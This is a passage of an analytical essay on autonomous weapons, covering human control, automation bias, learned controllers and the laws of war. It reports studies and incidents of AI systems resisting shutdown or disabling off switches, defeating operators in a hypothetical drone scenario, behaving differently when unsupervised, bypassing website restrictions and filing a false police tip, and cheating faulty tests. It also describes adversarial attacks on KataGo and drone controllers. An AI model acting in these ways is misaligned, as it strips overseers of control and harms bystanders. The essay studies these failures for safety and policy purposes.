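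Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004. The crew made the decision to fire, but they had only about a minute to make it. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew also lacked the fullest available picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

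The next day an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic. Automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots faced only nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew trained to trust the system would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

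More human control does not always prevent such errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed. The Vincennes crew, like the Patriot's, had to judge a radar track within minutes, but it trusted the computer too little rather than too much.

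### One operator and eight drones

A swarm makes the shortage of time worse, because several drones may need a decision at once. Suppose eight drones each request a decision every minute, and a proper check takes 20 seconds:

$$8 \times 20 = 160 \text{ seconds of work per minute}$$

The operator has 60 seconds for eight requests, or 7.5 seconds each. To check them all properly, the army would need three operators or would have to limit each drone to one request every 2 minutes and 40 seconds. One operator can keep up with three drones, but only by working without a pause.

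If this operator is in the loop and insists on 20 seconds per check, then after ten minutes the drones have sent 80 requests and the operator has answered 30. Most of the remaining 50 will be out of date before anyone looks at them. If the operator is on the loop and each drone attacks unless somebody objects within the minute, five of every eight attacks go ahead without a proper check.

Requests may also arrive in bunches, which an average doesn't show. If three drones send their requests at the same moment, the last one waits a minute for its answer. In that time, a lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour moves 500 metres, perhaps from open road into a village.

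Swarmer's operators approve a target once for several bombs. This reduces the number of approval requests, but the operators then know less about the circumstances in which the later bombs explode.

Even 20 seconds may be too little for a hard case. Mako and Al-Thani write for the Lieber Institute that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about that long on each target proposed by Lavender, a program that flagged suspected militants and reportedly had a 10% error rate. At that rate, about a hundred of every thousand approvals based only on the program's output would be mistakes. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the initial accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of that threshold. People controlled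 it, but they may have made it very permissive.

An army can add operators until each request gets its 20 seconds, but Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, thinks a deeper problem would remain. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he compares a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day, or about 180 times as many. Armies may attack lawful targets but do not have to, and they have held back partly because they could not find and attack them all. The AI system would remove that restraint even if operators checked every proposal without a mistake. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the figures are illustrative and the argument is theoretical.

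### Whether people defer to the machine

Even an operator with enough time to assess a machine's advice may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice without enough scrutiny, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is good. Recent experiments give mixed evidence on which tendency dominates, though much of the writing on military AI assumes that automation bias will.

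Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds, close to the 7.5 seconds in the example above, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

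In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of the rounds where it was given (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance.

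Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. The cadets' greater skill at the task could also explain it. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public, who were doing barely better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. But the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

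They also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, but these figures probably overstate distrust. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so a 44% rate across all rounds would mean that cadets rejected correct advice more than 80% of the time. The count probably includes many rounds in which cadets had already given the correct answer and kept it.

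Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though the researchers see the difference as well-calibrated trust. An army that overstated how well it had tested its software could mislead its operators in the same way.

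A larger experiment found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. A simulation study described in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* also suggests that people do not always give weight to an AI tool's output.

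These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey a computer, but weaker evidence that human approval is an effective control. The Israeli experiment compared trust in software with trust in a colleague, and a soldier who trusts software less can still approve too many strikes recommended by either. The cadets completed their survey in a median of 12 minutes, with no real targets and none of the fatigue of a long shift.

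The cadets' AI was also wrong about half the time, and an army is unlikely to field software that bad. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. As targeting software improves, it should make fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them.

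### Control before launch

Defenders of earlier control argue that a commander can judge a whole mission in advance, if it is narrow enough, rather than each attack separately. The commander sets limits on which types of target the drone may attack, in what area and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, accepts part of this. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

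One clear advantage of limits over approval is that they still work when commanders are tired. The pickups in the Pentagon's trial were parked outside the area of operations, so a boundary enforced by software would have ruled them out before any commander had to look at them.

The difficulty comes when conditions change after launch. Suppose a commander has good intelligence that civilians have left an area and an enemy unit is moving supplies along a road there. The commander sends a drone to attack any military lorry on a two-kilometre stretch during the next hour. Twenty minutes later, families fleeing a nearby village turn onto the road, some of them in old army lorries. The commander's decision was reasonable and the drone is carrying it out, but it will now attack lorries carrying civilians, which the commander did not intend.

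The boundary does not help, because the families are inside it. A shorter mission would have made their arrival less likely. If civilian vehicles enter the road at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a mission of $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-t}$$

That comes to 63% for an hour and 15% for ten minutes. A limit of one attack would protect only the lorries after the first.

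Restricting the type of target helps more. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, because these are much less likely to become civilian during a mission. Under that rule the drone could not have attacked lorries merely because an army was using them. The situation around a tank can still change, though, if villagers shelter beside it or its crew climbs out to surrender.

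These limits make a change in the scene less likely or less harmful, but they don't detect one. To notice a change, somebody has to keep watching, or the drone has to detect that the scene no longer matches what the commander expected. One proposal in Geneva would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene.

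That objection works for a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles over open sea, where very little can change in a few seconds, but not for a drone that hunts along a road for an hour. Horowitz similarly writes that autonomous weapons are easier to envisage on "cleaner" battlefields, and that an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight. Control before launch can replace approval when the mission is short, the area is predictable and the targets are hard to confuse with anything civilian. The case for having a person who can still intervene gets stronger as a mission departs from those conditions.

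But a person can intervene only while the link to the drone works. Designers could make a drone abandon its attack whenever it loses contact, but the enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer.

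## Why a learned controller may attack the wrong thing

Once jamming has cut off everyone who could stop an attack, nobody can correct the drone's software if it makes a mistake. The best-known story about such software going wrong is hypothetical and was never run, even in simulation.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023 about a simulated drone that turned on its operator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's account. In that account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave or refused the final permission. The drone lost points when the operator refused, so it killed the operator. When its trainers began deducting points for that, it destroyed the communication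 tower that carried the operator's orders.

Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). But Hamilton said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

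To see when he would be right, suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each and the operator forbids attacks on three of them.

| What the drone does | Original reward | With a 5-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys and attacks seven sites | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten | 10 | 5 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks all ten | 10 | 10 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but destroying the tower is still the best one. The drone gains from either attack only because it still scores for sites that the operator has ruled out, and only if silence counts as permission. If it needed a "yes" before each shot, it would score nothing after either attack.

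Hamilton's drone supposedly needed human approval, so the story doesn't quite make sense as he told it. The War Zone pointed out a similar problem, and also asked why the designers had only deducted points for attacks on their own side instead of making them impossible. The story isn't evidence of what any drone has done, but it illustrates a real weakness of reinforcement learning, which researchers have reproduced on a much smaller scale.

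### A reward that leaves something out

Training a controller to earn more reward does not teach it to avoid a harm that its designers forgot to count. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, studied this problem in simulated worlds no bigger than ten squares by ten. In some of them, the learner received one score while the researchers kept a second, hidden score that measured what they actually wanted.

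In one world the learner had to reach a goal through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption froze it until the end of the run. A button off to the side disabled the interruption. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, and each step took away one, up to 100 steps. If the direct route takes ten steps and the detour to the button adds four, going direct earns 40 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, an average of −30. Pressing the button first earns 36 every time.

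One learning algorithm, A2C, learned to disable its off switch. Another, Rainbow, did not, because it learned from the action that the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. The researchers had to change their code slightly to get this result. Whether a controller learns to resist being stopped can therefore depend on which action its training code records, a detail that people outside the development team are unlikely to ask about.

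Both algorithms failed in another world, where they lost 30 points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor was present. They learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. A drone could learn the same behaviour if its trainers penalised bad attacks only in runs with a working data link.

For an attack on the ground, the likeliest omission is less exotic. Suppose a controller earns 10 points for destroying a lorry and makes one decision a second, with the discount factor of 0.99 that Lockheed's team used. People are standing beside the lorry, and they will leave within a minute. An attack after 60 seconds is worth only

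$$10 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 5.5$$

points, so the controller attacks at once. A penalty of more than about 4.5 points for endangering the bystanders would make it wait. But somebody has to think of the penalty and then decide how many points a bystander is worth compared with a lorry.

The winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials shows how good a controller can look by the measure its designers chose. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits the controller's victory over the human pilot to "aggressive and precise maneuvers". According to the Center for Public Integrity, in earlier rounds it flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart. The contest scored damage, so a near miss did not lower the controller's score.

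Instructions can also leave things out. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown until its instructions ranked shutdown above the task. Clearer wording is not always enough. In simulated trials for Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steering a robot dog sometimes resisted shutdown even when explicitly told to allow it.

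On 9 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a larger set of cases in which its Claude models had worked around restrictions on real websites when they could not finish a task as given. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one model that hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run the calculations anyway. Another model, working through example tasks on random webpages, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

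Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It traces part of the problem to training, and The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is fixing or removing training environments that rewarded models for getting round restrictions. The cases involved language-model agents working on computers, not drones in the field, so they don't show how often a flight controller would misbehave. But they suggest that even a well-funded, expert company can reward the wrong thing without noticing.

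### Conditions that differ from training

A controller can have a good reward and still fail in a place unlike the one it trained in. Leike and colleagues demonstrated this with a bridge over lava. In training, two algorithms learned to cross the bridge, which was always in the same place. For the test, the researchers moved it by one square. After a million training steps, the algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the new layout, where a prompt crossing would have earned a positive score. Some runs went straight at the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

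The reward did include a penalty for entering the lava. But in training, "stay on the bridge" and "follow this row of squares" led to identical actions, so training didn't favour the rule that would still work after the bridge moved. A network that sees military lorries only on dirt roads might likewise learn to recognise the road instead of the lorry. Researchers can reduce the problem by varying the training conditions, but they can only include variations they think of.

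A change in the mix of vehicles can cause trouble even if the network recognises each one exactly as well as before. Suppose 500 vehicles use a road, of which 10 are military and 490 civilian. The network flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones:

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \text{ correct alerts} \qquad 0.02 \times 490 = 9.8 \text{ false alerts}$$

About 51% of the alerts are wrong, so a controller that attacked every vehicle the network flagged would hit slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones.

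If the manufacturer had tested the same network on 250 vehicles of each kind, the network would have produced about 237 correct alerts and 5 false ones, and the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that 98% of alerts were correct. For only one in twenty alerts to be false on the real road, the network would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of civilian vehicles, a twentieth of its 2% rate in the test. Requiring a higher score before each alert would reduce false alerts, but the network would miss more military vehicles.

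Real cases are hard to diagnose from outside. The Lancet-3 that swerved into debris may have done so because its tracker could not handle the scene, but the footage can't show that. The official who described the Pentagon's trial in June 2026 only suspected that earlier training had caused the proposed attacks on civilian pickups.

Software may also fail to detect that conditions have changed. In an assessment of earlier security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Investigators can read a language model's description of its reasoning, but a small flight policy produces only control settings.

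### An opponent looking for the flaw

An enemy will search for a controller's weak points, whereas snow exposes them only by chance. The most thorough public experiments on this used the board game Go. They are several years old but still useful, because the researchers could play thousands of games and count the results.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human player, could be exploited. They trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

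The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But a new attacker, trained against the protected version, learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. This worked in 1,007 of 1,052 games, even though KataGo was searching far enough ahead to play well above the level of the best humans. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

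Human amateurs could beat both attackers, which had learned only where KataGo was weak. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and used the ring trick without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others:

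| Defence | Against the old attack | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on positions from known attacks | Never lost | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | Lost a few per cent at most | Lost 81% of games to an attacker trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power |
| Build the program on a different kind of neural network | Also vulnerable | Also vulnerable |

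After the nine rounds, the defences made attackers use more computing power to beat a KataGo that searched further ahead. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a person can learn to avoid in one lesson. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

An enemy would seldom get thousands of practice games against a drone unless it captured one. It could then run the software as often as it liked, as the researchers did with KataGo. The computer on the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. An enemy on a battlefield can also change almost anything a camera sees, while an attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass.

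Later work on aircraft is less dramatic, and some is encouraging. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trains small drones against mixtures of opponents that have stopped learning, instead of only the latest one. *ASGARD* (2026) covers how to protect learned drone controllers from tampering with their commands. It cites an earlier experiment in which training against such attacks made them less successful but did not stop them completely.

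*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares a learned controller with a conventional one over 1,000 simulated trials in each condition. Under random disturbances, the largest departure from the path averaged 6.5 metres with the learned controller and 9.9 metres with the conventional one. When an adversary chose the disturbances, these averages rose to 8.0 and 12.1 metres, an increase of a little over a fifth for each. Learned software is therefore not always more fragile than conventional software, at least for holding a course, but an opponent has many more ways to interfere with the choice of a target.

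### The same mistake in every drone

An army that finds a good controller will probably copy it onto every drone it has. Suppose each of ten drones has a 1% chance of picking the wrong target on a mission. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten err together is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

which will never happen in practice. But if all ten run the same model and see much the same scene, whatever fools one may fool them all, and the chance of ten errors together could be as high as 1%.

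Over 1,000 missions, each group would make about 100 wrong attacks. The independent drones would spread theirs over about 96 missions, usually one at a time, while the identical drones would make theirs in 10 missions, ten at a time. A commander might notice one drone attacking the wrong target and call off the rest, but could do little about ten that attack at once.

Shared errors also defeat the safeguard of having drones check one another. When three drones vote on a target and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the drones share one model and one view, they make the same errors, so the majority will be wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single drone. A commander may then receive three confirmations that all result from the same mistake.

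Real swarms fall between these extremes, because drones look from different angles and at different moments. Buying models from several companies should help too, though perhaps less than expected. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two separately trained programs that ordinarily outplay people. Human players have since used the ring trick against several other programs.

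Drones that exchange messages can also pick up each other's errors during a mission. The closest experimental evidence concerns language-model agents writing code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

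Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record. Rejecting cheats was a poor remedy. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record went on to cheat, even though the one they saw was usually marked "rejected".

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30% of agents when the honest ones kept quiet, but 12% when they posted warnings.

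The effect did not carry over to the networks' second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the six commercial models in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

The findings apply more directly to systems like Scout AI's, in which language models plan a mission and pass parts of it to one another, than to fielded drones, whose trackers and flight policies do not read a record of their teammates' work. They are also a reason to test such language-model agents together rather than one at a time, because the same model with the same instructions behaved very differently when it worked with others.

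### Limits, rules and abort switches

The simplest safeguard is a geographic boundary outside which the drone cannot attack. It works even if the controller has learned something absurd, because it doesn't depend on recognising anything. But it relies on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. If false navigation signals shift that estimate by 400 metres, the area where the drone can attack shifts by the same distance and may then include a village.

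*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) tests learned drone controllers against false satellite signals that make obstacles seem farther away than they are. The false signals mainly caused needless detours, and a controller trained with artificial errors coped best. The attack was designed to distort the controllers' picture of obstacles, not to make the mission fail, so the mild outcome is only modest reassurance about boundaries.

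Engineers can also surround the learned part with hand-written rules, such as a minimum height or a maximum number of attacks. Such rules are easy to inspect and need not weaken the system much. KataGo with the passing rule still won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it. But a rule can refer only to things the software can measure. An altimeter is enough to enforce a minimum height of 50 metres, but a rule against attacking civilians needs a network to recognise them, so it is only as reliable as that network.

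An opponent can also learn where a rule's limits lie. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents took turns writing attacks on a humanoid robot and defences for it. The defenders added checks on whether the robot's reported movements were plausible, including a speed limit. A later attack faked the robot's progress at just under that limit. The robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack, in 10 of 40 with an attack and no defence, and in 25 of 120 with both. The defences rescued some missions, but overall the robot did no better with them, partly because the newer attacks targeted the defences.

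An abort function is most useful if it bypasses the learned controller. The War Zone suggested a separate mechanism that shuts off a drone's weapons, engine or sensors. A policy cannot learn to ignore a switch that physically disconnects the warhead. If the abort command is instead an input to the policy, its effect depends on training, and A2C's handling of its off switch illustrates this risk. Both kinds of abort need a working communications link, or a timer that triggers the abort when contact fails.

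Anthropic combined several of these measures in response to its own incidents. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which is roughly equivalent to a geographic limit on a drone, and added tools that detect and block unsafe actions. The Tribune reports that the tools blocked every known case. That is useful, but KataGo also became very good at beating the old attack before a new one appeared. Anthropic says that training may not be enough without restricted access and constant monitoring. A drone can still be restricted when it is out of contact, but nobody can monitor it.

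### What testing can establish

Suppose a drone completes 200 independent trials without a single wrong attack. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{200}$. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

At 95% confidence, the trials rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, or 15 wrong attacks in every 1,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and they should start counting again after any update that might change the drone's behaviour. About 200 test flights preceded the Welsh swarm trial, which is respectable for a demonstration but a small sample for measuring rare errors.

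The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Two hundred flights over one range on clear days, against the same parked lorry, are closer to one repeated trial than to 200 independent ones. A better test would include plenty of civilian traffic, damaged vehicles, bad weather and a poor radio link. Developers could also run the software on drones flown by people, without giving it control of the weapon, and record what it would have attacked. This would cheaply gather thousands of realistic cases, though it can't show how the controller's own flying would have changed its sensor data.

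Even 3,000 clean trials are weak evidence of how a drone will behave against an opponent who is trying to cause a failure. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses that their attackers found. Testers therefore need a team, or a program, whose only job is to make the drone attack the wrong thing. If it succeeds, the army knows that the drone has a weakness. Leike and colleagues point out that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there isn't one, so if the attempt fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the team or program tried.

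### Whether people would do better

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people make these mistakes too. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner that their computer had identified correctly. A tired or frightened soldier may fire at the wrong vehicle, and a learned controller does not get tired. The reply is fair, and no number of software failures can show that a person should have made the decision instead.

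To answer the question, researchers would give the same scenes to experienced operators, to the software, and to operators using the software, with the same camera footage and the same time to decide. The scenes would contain civilians and military vehicles in realistic proportions, and a team would design some of them to deceive both the people and the software. For each group, the researchers would count both wrong attacks and missed legitimate targets, since a system that never fires makes no wrong attacks. The West Point experiment with cadets does not answer the question because it measured how people respond to advice.

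Comparing error rates would not be enough either, because the number of attacks also matters. People who make wrong attacks 3% of the time make 3 mistakes in 100 attacks, while software that errs 1% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 attacks. The comparison would also have to record whether the mistakes happened singly or all at once, because ten copies of one model are more likely than ten human operators to make the same mistake together.

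An army with a large archive of drone footage could do much of this without firing a shot, at least where later pictures show what each vehicle really was. But old footage can't show how an enemy would adapt to the new controller, and in Go the worst failures appeared when opponents adapted.

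## Whether such an attack can be lawful, and who answers for it

Under the law of armed conflict, whether an attack is lawful depends mainly on what the people behind it knew, what they expected to happen and what precautions they took. The law sets no permitted error rate, so an attack that kills civilians by mistake can be lawful, and a drone can carry out an unlawful attack even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Lawfulness is harder to judge when software picked the target twenty minutes after the last person made a decision.

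### The rules for an attack

The main legal text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the rule of *distinction*, which requires armies to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. A lorry or a bridge is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it, "in the circumstances ruling at the time", offers a definite military advantage. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

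*Proportionality*, in Articles 51 and 57, applies even when the target is military. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no formula for weighing the two. Suppose a commander expects a strike on a tank to kill two people in the house next door. The strike may be lawful if the tank is holding up a brigade at the only river crossing. It very likely is not if the engine has failed and the crew has left, though a drone's camera might show the same picture in both cases.

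Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take *precautions*. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians as low as they can. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

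The Protocol binds only the states that have ratified it, which numbered 175 in June 2025 according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye did not sign. The makers of the Altius, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 are therefore based in countries that are not parties to the Protocol.

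Those countries still have to follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they regard them as binding. According to the ICRC's online casebook, customary law has parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities for wars between states and for civil wars. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The basic rules for an attack are therefore much the same in Libya's civil war as in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

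### Whether a machine can make these judgments

At a CCW meeting in 2015, the campaign group Article 36 (2015), which takes its name from the Protocol's rule on weapons reviews, warned against forgetting that the law is "a human framework, addressed to humans". The argument against letting drones choose targets builds on that idea:

1. An attack is lawful only if somebody has judged that the target is military, that the harm to civilians would not be excessive and that the precautions are adequate.
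2. This judgment has to fit the particular target and the circumstances at the time.
3. Only a person can make it, because software calculates and does not reason about law.
4. When a drone selects its own target, no person makes it.
5. The drone's attack is therefore unlawful.

The need for a judgment follows fairly directly from Article 57, which places its duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. The claim that only a person can make that judgment is more open to dispute. If software told tanks from buses better than any gunner, more people would die if a gunner had to decide. This objection is strong for distinction, because there is usually a correct answer. It is weaker for proportionality, because reasonable commanders disagree about what is excessive, and nobody has a set of correct answers to train the software on. A network trained on past decisions would apply earlier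 commanders' priorities to a battle they never saw.

Whichever side is right in that dispute, most defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a person does make the judgment, because the commander makes it when activating the weapon and the software only carries it out. Whether this argument works depends on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean a single explosion or an hour-long mission with ten explosions. The commander's judgment before launch covers the whole mission if the mission is one attack, but if each explosion is a separate attack, nobody judged the later ones.

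The duty to call off an attack poses a difficulty for this reply. It applies once a problem "becomes apparent", but the Protocol does not specify to whom. Read literally, this would let a commander escape the duty by not watching, which can hardly be the purpose of a rule about protecting civilians. On a better reading, the duty affects the choice of weapon. A commander who can foresee that the situation may change should use a weapon that somebody can stop, or limit the mission so tightly that a change is unlikely.

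### A soldier who surrenders

Article 41 protects an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if he stops fighting and does not try to escape. It also protects soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves. The attacker must spare anyone he recognises, or should recognise, as being in either position.

Suppose a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands when a drone is 300 metres away and flying at 20 metres a second. A pilot with a working link has 15 seconds to notice and turn the drone away. If the pilot has already marked the soldier and lost the link, terminal guidance will keep following the soldier's outline. The reply about activation is fairly convincing in this case, because the soldier was a lawful target when the pilot marked him, and artillery is not unlawful merely because nobody can surrender to a shell in flight.

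The reply is much less convincing for a drone that hunts soldiers for an hour with no link. If each soldier it finds has a 5% chance of being wounded or trying to surrender, the chance that at least one of twenty is protected is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A commander who knows that the software cannot recognise surrender should expect such a weapon to attack someone the law protects. Using it anyway comes close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 prohibits.

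Developers could train a network to recognise raised hands, but this wouldn't protect soldiers who are unconscious. Enemy soldiers would also learn that the gesture stops the drone, and some would fake surrender to keep fighting. The Protocol prohibits that as perfidy, but an army that lost soldiers to false surrenders would be tempted to make the software require stronger evidence before holding fire.

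### A swarm that changes its target

Suppose a commander sends six drones to destroy an air-defence radar. She expects the strike to kill at most one civilian and accepts that risk because the radar threatens aircraft due to fly over that night. Two drones destroy the radar. The software then reassigns the other four to an army fuel lorry parked outside a farmhouse.

The lorry is a military objective, so the new attack may satisfy the rule of distinction. But the commander weighed the harm to civilians near the radar against its military value. She has not considered the lorry, which is worth less to her, or the family who may be in the house. Her judgment covers the second attack only if she allowed for it before launch. She might have done so by approving a list of targets after checking the surroundings of each, or by approving a rule such as "any air-defence vehicle more than 300 metres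 from a building".

The way a swarm divides its work can also conflict with the duty of precaution. Software that minimises flying time, as in the search with two drones, would choose a lorry beside a school over an identical one in an empty field a kilometre further on. The duty would require a human planner to choose the lorry in the field. For the swarm to comply, its designers would have to include danger to civilians in the calculation, and the drones would need some way to measure it.

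Jamming can also block the message that the radar has already been destroyed. The drones may then hit the wreck while medics are treating the crew beside it, even though another strike would offer no military advantage.

### An order to attack anything in an area

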